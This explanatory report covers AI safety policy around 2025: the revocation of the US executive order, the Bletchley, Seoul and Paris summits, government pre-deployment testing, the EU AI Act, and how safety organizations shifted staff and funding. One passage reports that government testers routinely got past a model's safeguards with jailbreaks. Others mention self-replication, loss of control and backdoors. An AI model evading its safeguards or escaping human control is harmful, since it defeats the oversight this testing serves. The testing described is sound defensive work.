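# AI safety policy work in allied countries after the US change of course in 2025

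## Governments and AI safety before 2025

AI safety policy deals with severe harm from the most capable AI systems: help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, and systems that escape human control. During 2023 and 2024, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and several Asian governments each adopted some AI safety policies and linked their efforts through summits and a network of public institutes. In early 2025, the US federal government turned away from safety as a policy goal. Organizations that had focused mainly on US policy then gave more attention to US allies and partners, including the EU, the UK, Canada, Norway, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and India. People in the field disagree about whether those governments can do what the US government would have done.

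### Frontier developers and their home governments

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions in biology and summarize a contract, whereas older systems each did one job. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, described frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a model can drop out of the category when better ones appear.

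Sixteen companies signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Nine have their headquarters in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven come from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. None is British, although Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its head office in London.

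A government has the most power over companies on its own territory, where it can demand records, question executives and inspect premises. A foreign government can set conditions for selling in its market, which gives it real influence if the market is large. But it cannot easily regulate a training run in a Texas data center or a model that the developer uses only internally. For that, it depends on the company's consent or on help from the company's home government.

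What a government might want to do about a dangerous model comes down to four functions:

- gathering information, meaning that officials know who is training what, with how much computing power, and what the company's own tests found;
- testing models, preferably before public release (pre-deployment testing);
- making binding rules, with penalties behind them;
- stopping a release or a training run.

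A ministry may hold extensive information about a model that no official has examined, and a testing institute that finds a serious fault may only be able to tell the developer. By the end of 2024, governments had made fair progress on information and testing, less on binding rules, and very little on the power to stop a developer.

### What Washington had built

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 actions in the order for over 50 federal entities. The requirement to share safety test results took up one short section, 4.2.

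The 2023 US executive order on AI directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). The term covered large, broadly trained models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, for example by making it much easier for a non-expert to produce a chemical or biological weapon. Companies had to report their training plans and the security around them, as well as who held the model's weights (the numbers set during training, which a thief would need to copy the model) and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how someone could misuse it. Until the government had written its own testing guidance, companies had to report only the results of any red-teaming they had chosen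 to do on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over events and self-replication, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

The order used computing power as a stand-in for a model's capabilities, which cannot be measured before the model exists. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also applied to owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take a little under twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of the theoretical maximum.

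The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president prepare American industry to support national defense. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the Act allowed it to require reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The bureau proposed to use that power to collect information from "U.S. companies", and no ally had an equivalent power over OpenAI or Anthropic.

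The bureau sent a mandatory survey to developers on January 26, 2024. Its proposed rule, published that September, would have turned the survey into quarterly reports covering the past quarter and plans for the next six months. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, when the policy archive AGORA collected the copy used in its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

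Officials sometimes overstated what the scheme did. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in an Associated Press story reprinted by Carrier Management (2024) that the government wanted to know AI systems were safe before release, and that "companies need to meet that bar". Section 4.2 required developers to disclose their results, good or bad, but it set no safety standard and did not stop them from releasing a model the next day. The order was also easy to undo, since a later president could revoke it. President Trump's order of January 2025 in the Federal Register (2025) already referred to Biden's as revoked.

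A separate body, the US AI Safety Institute, was responsible for testing. The Commerce Department set it up after the order, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency, and in June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the agreements as not legally binding. American testing was therefore voluntary, as British testing was, though a developer may find it harder to refuse its own government.

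### Bletchley and Seoul

Two days after Biden signed the order, the UK opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration along with the EU. The declaration recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It said frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but it created no duties for any company. Its agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop national policies based on them, noting that national approaches might differ.

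The lasting results were two initiatives announced around the summit. The UK government told Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, and that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in machine learning, would lead a "State of the Science" report. The institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the report grew into the International AI Safety Report.

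Testing was harder to secure. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to pre-deployment testing. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had yet to give AISI that access by late April 2024. Britain had assembled testers but had no law that would require an American company to give them a model.

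The UK and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on May 21 and 22, 2024, and sought more specific commitments from the companies. The sixteen signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes how such a framework should work. The company defines thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. It checks how close a model is to them before release and, where appropriate, during training. It explains which safeguards would keep the risk below the thresholds and what it will do if they fail. In the extreme, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

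That last promise was the closest any of the 2023 and 2024 summits came to creating a power to stop a model, and only the companies held that power. Each developer sets the threshold, measures how close its model is to it and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The text states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold and that companies should publicly explain any change of approach, but it includes no penalty.

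The commitments also gave a special role to "home governments", defined by where a company has its headquarters. Home governments may help set the thresholds. Companies should consider evaluations by them, among other bodies, and share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", including home governments. For nine of the sixteen signatories, the home government is that of the US. A body like AISI could also count as a trusted actor, but the companies decide whom they trust. Although the UK and South Korea had negotiated the arrangement, it therefore still assumed that the US government would take an interest.

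Supporters were fairly open that the commitment was a first step. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that the commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, also saw it as a foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, stressed more immediate benefits, saying it would bring shared standards sooner and help the public judge whether each company was doing enough.

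Governments also made promises in Seoul. Twenty-seven nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for models that could help to build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A smaller group of ten countries and the EU declared an ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). China, which had joined the Bletchley agreement, was not in that group, though the Chinese company Zhipu had signed the company commitments.

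### Joint tests and the Network

By the autumn of 2024, governments were testing AI models before release. The US and UK institutes ran separate but complementary tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release on October 22. The tests covered biology, cyberattack skills, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported small differences from earlier models on cyber tasks. In the US institute's tests, the model solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. In the UK institute's tests, which used a different set of tasks, it solved 36% of those at apprentice level, against 29%.

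The safeguard results were less reassuring. The US institute got past the model's built-in protections in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse). AISI, using some methods of its own, could do so routinely. Both noted that other models had shown the same weakness. Neither institute had the authority to delay the release until the weakness was fixed.

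A second joint test covered OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. The version the institutes received had trouble using software tools, and their staff had to build workarounds. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* therefore warned that a better-optimized version might score higher on many of the tests, and it made no claims about other versions of o1. Specialists from the National Security Agency helped the US institute with its cyber tests, and the National Institutes of Health helped with biology. AISI withheld its biological findings on both models, so the public saw only American results in that domain.

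The network that leaders had promised in Seoul first met in San Francisco on November 20 and 21, 2024, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the meeting, and the US AI Safety Institute was the network's first chair. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) began with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Its mission statement described a forum for technical experts, and the Network had no power to make rules. Its members dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025.

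NIST's fact sheet *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* describes a modest start. Specialists from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, multilingual ability and a form of hallucination (false output presented as fact). The main lesson was that small differences in how two teams set up the same test can change the result. Meta had already published the model's weights, so the trial did not need a developer's cooperation and does not show whether the Network could have obtained an unreleased model. Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, with the largest share, $7.2 million over four years, coming from South Korea.

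### The European law

The EU legislated instead. Its AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, including American developers.

The Act sets two tiers of duties for developers of general-purpose models. The lower tier applies to all such models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give adequate information to businesses that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. The upper tier adds safety and security duties for a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. Their developers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious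 incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion.

The Act also classifies models by computing power. It presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the American reporting threshold. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have been subject to the EU's full safety duties, even though it was below the general threshold in Biden's order.

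On paper the Act covered all four functions, including a power for the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The Act could not stop a training run in California or a release in the United States, but it might still affect them through the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies to follow EU rules worldwide because separate products would cost more. The duties on general-purpose models were not due to start until August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers were to follow a year later.

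That timetable makes it harder to tell what the American change of course caused. European lawmakers had fixed the dates before the US election of November 2024, and the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, was already organizing the drafting of a code of practice to spell out the duties. AISI was a year old by then. The British government had announced in May 2024 that the institute would open an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it wanted to test (*AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Much of the growth in European and British safety work during 2025 would probably have happened under any American president. The American contribution to the joint tests and the Network was less secure because it depended on an executive order, two non-binding memoranda and the president's priorities.

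## The United States changes course, January to June 2025

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in one document, including the 2023 order on AI. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists that order as item 59 and gives no reason specific to AI. In the same document, Trump also told the national security adviser to review every national security memorandum of the Biden years, including one on AI from October 2024.

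The revocation ended the only legal duty Washington had placed on frontier developers, which was to report to the Commerce Department on their training plans, security and red-teaming. It also removed the presidential order behind the department's proposal for quarterly reports. The Defense Production Act remained law, so a later president could restore the duty by signing a new order.

Three days later, Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The word "safety" does not appear in the order. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with the new policy, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it. The White House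 budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI.

The order set up a review, so parts of Biden's program could survive if officials judged them compatible with American dominance. For allies, the most important part was the US AI Safety Institute, AISI's partner in the joint tests and the Network's first chair. The order did not name the institute, and the administration did not announce its plans for it until June.

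### Vance in Paris

The next international summit after Seoul, the AI Action Summit, opened in Paris on February 10, three weeks after the revocation. France hosted it, with India as co-host. Vice President JD Vance spoke on the second day. It was his first major policy speech in office, according to *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), an Associated Press story published in the Los Angeles Times.

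JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, which depends on reliable power plants and chip factories. He also argued that the loudest calls for regulation often come from companies that already lead the market, so governments should ask whether a safety rule would benefit the public or the incumbent.

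That question fits Biden's order poorly, though it is reasonable to ask of any rule. The general reporting duty began at 10²⁶ operations, far more than graduate students and most of the start-ups that Vance said he wanted to protect could afford. The lower threshold for biological models could have applied to smaller groups.

Vance said the administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments were tightening their rules on American technology companies, and that "America cannot and will not accept that". He criticized the EU's Digital Services Act for making platforms take down content and police "so-called misinformation". He also said the costs of complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had led some smaller firms to block European users altogether. The EU had good reason to see these remarks as aimed at it, because its duties on general-purpose AI models were due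 to start within six months and would fall largely on American companies.

Vance also made other countries an offer in the speech. He wanted the United States to be the "partner of choice" for countries and businesses as they used more AI, and he invited other governments to copy the American approach to regulation if it suited them. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to work with allies on extending those protections. He warned against buying technology from authoritarian states. But he also said that building trust required international rules that encouraged AI development, and that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States. Allies could expect American products and some help against hostile states if they regulated American companies lightly. The speech offered little to governments that wanted to examine American models before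 release.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, supported the speech. Its paper *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* concluded that the US government did not want to join any effort to slow or pause AI development, and described the invitation to Europe as the most important part of the speech.

### The statement that two governments did not sign

The summit produced a joint statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. Scott (2025) noted in *At Paris AI Summit, US, EU, Other Nations Lay Out Divergent Goals* that neither country had refused such a statement since the summits began in 2023. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the text with its 60 signatories, which were 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China signed, as did Australia, Canada, France,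 India, Japan, Norway, Singapore and South Korea. All ten members of the Network signed except the United States and the United Kingdom, whose institutes had run the joint pre-deployment tests.

The signatories agreed to little on safety. The declaration set six priorities, including wider access to AI, the future of work and environmental sustainability, but created no duties for frontier developers. It commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments without adding to them. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, many civil society organizations that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed with the declaration. Whether a government signed was therefore weak evidence of whether it cared about frontier risks.

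The US government gave no reason for its refusal. Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported no explanation on the day, and the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, later wrote that Washington had declined to set out its reasons. PYMNTS, a financial news site, cited a source close to the organizers who had expected the refusal because of American resistance to strict regulation. This is a guess at the motive, and the statement contained no strict regulation, though its support for a UN dialogue on AI governance may have been enough to prompt the refusal.

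The British government told the BBC that it agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign because it found too little "practical clarity" on global governance and too little on the harder questions of national security (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street denied that it had followed the Trump administration, saying "This isn't about the US". In July a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She pointed out that the UK had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

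Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organization Full Fact thought the refusal risked Britain's credibility on AI safety. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street had denied having a similar motive.

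If the British account is accurate, the UK refused because the text was too weak on security, while the US probably refused because it disliked the whole enterprise. Britain renamed its institute three days later, which fits that account. But Trump had also just decided to impose steel and aluminum tariffs that would affect Britain, and the British government clearly had reason to avoid another quarrel with him, so it may have refused for both reasons.

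### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He presented the change as relief from censorship and regulation, saying, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." This was an odd description of the old institute, which could not impose binding rules. In an opinion article the next day, Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick also promised to hold AI systems to national security standards.

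The stated plans for CAISI kept much of the old institute's technical work. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would stay inside NIST and be the industry's main government contact for testing. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate capabilities that could threaten national security, and help write guidelines and voluntary standards. The evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The old institute had already run cyber and biological tests. CAISI would also work with the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security.

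The list of risks did not include systems that escape human control. Under Biden's order, the government had asked companies for the results of any self-replication tests they had run. The word "demonstrable" suggests that the administration wanted to leave out dangers it considered speculative, although the statement gave examples and did not rule out other tests.

The department told CAISI to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries, including for hidden backdoors, and to report on the state of international competition. It also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This meant that AISI's closest testing partner now had instructions to oppose some of the laws that other members of the Network might write.

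The announcement did not mention the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its reference to establishing voluntary agreements could have meant keeping those, replacing them or signing others. It gave CAISI a short list of tasks but did not say how many of the institute's staff would stay or what budget they would have, so it is better evidence of what the administration wanted than of what CAISI could do.

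### Had Washington left the field?

Observers disagreed about these months, and some thought the United States had abandoned AI safety. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times called the administration the "glaring outlier" in a global pledge on responsible AI. Russell Wald of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told Reuters, in remarks relayed by PYMNTS, that he saw an "unequivocal shift" in Vance's speech and that safety would no longer be the primary focus. The revocation supports this view more strongly than the speech does, because it removed a legal duty already in force. CAISI's diplomatic task also supports it, and suggests that the government had done more than lose interest, since it assigned staff to resist other countries' rules.

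Others thought the administration had dropped the word "safety" and kept a narrower security program. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie called the change a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. MacKenzie's organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation, might have been expected to protest because it campaigns for AI safeguards. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) predicted that the institute would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI but still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. Carvao described a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation" that left the commitment to standards intact. Vance's promises in Paris to stop hostile states from misusing AI are part of this security program.

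The narrower description is accurate for testing, at least as a matter of policy. The US did depart from its earlier course on information, because the duty to report had ended and the June announcement did not replace it. It also changed course on diplomacy, moving from organizing joint work on safety to opposing regulation abroad. The US government had never had the power to stop a model's release, so nothing changed in that area.

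The order of events also helps explain what advocates did next. Almost all the evidence that a security program had survived came in June. An organization deciding in February or March where to assign its staff knew of a revoked order, a review with an uncertain result and the speech in Paris. It could reasonably conclude that the federal government was no longer open to AI safety policy work.

### Britain and the EU were moving too

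The governments those organizations turned to were also changing their positions. On February 14, three days after Vance spoke, British Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

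Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The subjects of its joint tests with the Americans are largely consistent with this. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) gave another motive, to match what the public expected of such a body. His department would continue to handle bias through other programs.

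These reasons are hard to separate from the American context. Vance had attacked ideological bias and censorship in AI in his speech, and within days the British institute publicly excluded bias and free speech from its remit. British officials did not mention Washington in their explanations, and Kyle's account of the motive may be complete. But a name with "security" in it was plainly easier to defend to the Trump administration than one with "safety".

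The British change was smaller than the American one in an important respect. Citing the international report led by Bengio, Kyle said that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the government could not afford to ignore this. CAISI's list of risks four months later did not include risks from the models themselves. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models, wherever they came from. In his written statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2025), he promised to share the research with allies.

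The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected that the UK institute's new partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, marked a turn toward using frontier AI in defense and national security. AI Now argued that such use carries serious risks of its own because the models have cyber vulnerabilities. The renaming also came with an agreement between the government and Anthropic on using AI in public services, so Britain was becoming a customer of a company whose models its institute tested.

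British AI legislation was still only an ambition. Twycross wrote in July that the government intended to introduce an AI law that would minimize the burden on businesses and fit within a broader global approach to AI security. The US opposed new regulation, so it was unclear what that global approach would be.

The EU's AI Act was already law, but Scott reported from Paris that officials in Brussels and other EU capitals were reassessing how strictly to apply it, as companies complained that it would put Europe at a disadvantage. French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit, "We will simplify", and said that Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Commission President Ursula von der Leyen defended a distinctive European approach, but her main announcement was €50 billion in public support for AI, alongside €150 billion in planned corporate investment.

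This mood predated Vance's speech. As Scott pointed out, Macron had asked for lighter rules while the Act was still being negotiated, but he lost that argument at the time. Macron still supported some regulation, and said in Paris that AI needed rules to move forward. Scott nevertheless judged that Macron's preference for fewer new rules and more investment had become the standard view across the bloc. That was one journalist's assessment on the day the summit closed, and no one had yet amended the Act.

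## How safety organizations moved staff, money and attention from 2025

Safety work aimed at allied governments grew in 2025, though there is no well-documented case of an organization cutting its Washington work to pay for it. AI safety policy organizations had good reason to shift time from Washington to Brussels and London after the Paris summit, but their annual reports show a smaller shift than one might expect. The best-documented of them, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), expanded in Britain and the United States at the same time. Others had European programs before Trump took office, and several Washington think tanks kept working mainly on American policy.

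The whole field was growing, which makes a reallocation hard to detect. If an organization with most of its staff in London hires two more people there and five in Washington, it puts more effort into Britain but a smaller share of its total. Measuring that share would require figures for staff time or spending by country in both 2024 and 2025, but the fullest published budgets divide spending by type, such as salaries and rent, rather than by country. The evidence therefore consists mostly of total budgets, new offices and programs, and project start dates.

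### GovAI grew in London and Washington

GovAI, founded in 2016, studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI and trains people to work in the field. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), it spent $6.07 million in 2024 and grew from about 20 full-time staff to 30. Even under Biden, it spent "comparatively less time" with policymakers in the United States than in Britain and the EU. Its policy director, Markus Anderljung, had become a vice-chair for drafting the EU's code of practice, and colleagues were advising the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on the scope of the AI Act. Some staff were seconded to the British technology ministry and AISI. In the US, GovAI dealt mainly with NIST, which was starting to write standards for managing frontier risks.

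GovAI planned to do more in the United States in 2025. It wanted more research tailored to American policymakers, new staff to lead that research, and a fellowship in Washington. GovAI must have finished the report containing this plan after the Paris summit, since the text already uses AISI's new name. It may have drafted the plan earlier, but it kept the plan in after Vance's speech at the summit.

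GovAI then did much of what it had planned. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), spending almost doubled to $11.9 million and the staff grew from around 30 to 40. GovAI ran its first Washington fellowship in October 2025 and hired two visiting researchers to work on US policy. For 2026, it planned a Washington office, a larger fellowship there, and a part-time course for think tank researchers and for staff in Congress and the executive branch.

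GovAI also grew in Britain. In April 2025 it moved from Oxford to central London, where it hosted two of the year's three groups of fellows. The number of fellows rose from 36 to 81, although GovAI's director gives the 2025 figure as 74 in his introduction to the same report. GovAI had already chosen the London office when it finished its report for 2024. It said it wanted a larger pool of recruits and to be closer to policymakers and other civil society organizations, reasons unrelated to Trump. The move also explains part of the budget increase. Facilities and equipment rose from about 10% of spending to about 20%, which would account for roughly $1.8 million of the $5.8 million increase.

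The subject of GovAI's American work changed in 2025. Its researchers advised US policymakers on promoting AI exports, measuring AI's effects on jobs, and the cost of building data centers in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. They published one of the papers on jobs with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning Washington think tank. The administration wanted AI dominance, so these subjects suited it far better than mandatory testing would have. GovAI's European work still concerned the duties of companies that train the most capable models.

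This is the best evidence that GovAI shifted the focus of its work on safety regulation to Europe. But its research on biological threats and companies' safety frameworks was useful to any government, and for 2026 it planned to study how developers could comply with new legal requirements in California and New York as well as the EU.

### Groups that already worked on Europe

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which does legal research and advises governments, also grew in 2025, from 20 to 28 staff, and expected to grow by another 50% in 2026, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). It has separate teams for American and EU law and ran a summer fellowship on EU law. Its director, Christoph Winter, gave the AI Office legal advice on the code of practice. LawAI also reports that he testified before the European Parliament on "law-following AI", meaning systems designed to obey the law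 even when a user tells them to break it. The headcount covers both teams, so it does not show whether LawAI's European work grew faster than its American work.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, is the clearest case of an organization committed to Europe from the start. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the EU as "the best available lever" for overseeing new technologies, citing the size of the European market and the EU's record as a legislator. Those reasons would hold whoever was in the White House. CFG spent €7.28 million in 2025 and had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff. These totals overstate its AI work because CFG also runs programs on biotechnology, brain technology and climate interventions.

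CFG's growth was also fragile. Its income for the year was only €5.58 million, and it drew the rest of its spending from reserves to expand before it had secured new funding. For 2026, it aimed to find more donors and stay the same size. If American policy had brought a lot of new money to Brussels, an established think tank there would probably have received some, but CFG's accounts show little sign of that.

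Some American organizations also had work under way in Europe. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, had a policy researcher following the EU code. She and a colleague from Pour Demain, another policy group, wrote a public guide to it. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with civil society groups, took part in drafting the code from the beginning. We can't tell from either case whether the organization did less in Washington as a result.

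The Future Society, a nonprofit with bases in Europe and the US, lists European, international and American AI governance as separate areas of work. Its *Press Room*, a rough guide to the attention it received, lists seven items from 2025 and 2026. Three concern EU rules or European AI, three concern a campaign for international "red lines" that AI must not cross, and one concerns a proposed US federal database of AI threats. This is consistent with a tilt toward Europe and the UN, but press coverage follows events, and the EU had more new AI rules for journalists to write about. The Future Society has published no staff or budget figures that would show whether its work shifted that way.

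Four safety organizations in Europe already existed before 2025, so their work with European governments is not in itself a response to Trump. SaferAI, which rates how well developers manage risk, is French. The Simon Institute works in Geneva, close to the UN bodies it advises. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank on extreme risks, and ControlAI, which campaigns for binding limits on the most powerful systems, both started in London. Showing that any of them changed direction because of Washington would require dated staff or budget figures from before and after the Paris summit, and no such figures support the claim.

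### Groups that stayed with Washington

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, gave no sign of leaving US policy work. It reported in its *2025 Year in Review* (2025) that it had "significantly expanded" its research and policy work during the year. One of the questions it set itself for 2026 was how to divide oversight of AI between federal, state and private actors, a list that did not include foreign governments.

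An organization that had lost hope in the White House could work with Congress or state legislatures before trying a foreign government. California and New York are home to large technology companies and can regulate them directly, while a ministry in Ottawa or Oslo has much less leverage over them. Some of the effort that left federal policy in 2025 therefore probably stayed in the United States.

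Congress also remained open to safety groups. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, describes a 2025 policy conference in its annual review, *AI in 2025*. Speakers including Congressman Bill Foster, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress discussed chip export controls, data center security, energy, national defense and safety evaluations. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, asked the audience to "bury the hatchet" and combine innovation with American values. His appeal suggests that some advocates responded to the new administration by changing their arguments rather than relocating, much as GovAI did when it took up exports and data centers.

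The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University carried out a strategic review in 2025. In CSET's *2025 Annual Report*, its executive director attributes the review to a change of leadership, so it is less clearly a response to the new politics than the other cases.

These groups also share people, so it is artificial to treat the Washington and European camps as rivals. Helen Toner, one of the speakers at the conference, became CSET's interim executive director and sits on GovAI's board. Former GovAI fellows have taken jobs at LawAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and AISI, and other alumni of its programs have gone to the US Senate. Staff in several governments can use research from any of these organizations, such as a study of how to audit a frontier developer, wherever it was written.

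### Where the money came from

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder in the field. It advises Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most philanthropic money for AI safety. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving said it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. It had increased its funding for such research that year and was "playing catch-up". This explains a change in the type of work it funded, but is not evidence that it moved money from Washington to allied governments. The same reasoning would have applied if Biden's policies had continued.

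Coefficient Giving also welcomed other donors, including Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who want to fund AI safety. Coefficient Giving argued that the field still received too little money for the size of the risks. GovAI received money from both organizations in 2024 and 2025, so at least some American philanthropy supported work in Britain well before the change of course and continued afterwards.

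By late 2024, before Trump returned to office, there were probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States working on AI. Many received little or nothing from the field's main American funder because they did not want to appear to be under American influence. This made it harder for American foundations to redirect grants from Washington to Brussels or London after the Paris summit, since accepting a grant might weaken the recipient's standing with its own government. The worry probably grew in 2025, as the US administration began to attack foreign technology rules and European politicians became more sensitive about dependence on America.

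European foundations were an obvious alternative, but they did not necessarily want to fund the same work. The European AI & Society Fund pools money from foundations and gives it to groups concerned with rights and the public interest. According to its report *Our impact in 2024*, it raised more than €5 million in new funding that year and gained four new partners, for a total of 17. In 2025 it supported 60 organizations in 27 countries, according to its *Annual report 2025*.

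More than half of the European AI & Society Fund's grant recipients in 2025 were social and environmental justice organizations. They brought lawsuits, studied the market power of large technology companies and documented harm to marginalized communities. Very little of this work concerned biological weapons or loss of control over AI. The fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* described "turbulent geopolitics" and growing restrictions on activism worldwide, including raids on the offices of some public interest groups. Eighteen funding partners have since pledged €10 million. American policy was no doubt part of the turbulence, but the fund was responding to much more than a change in AI safety policy.

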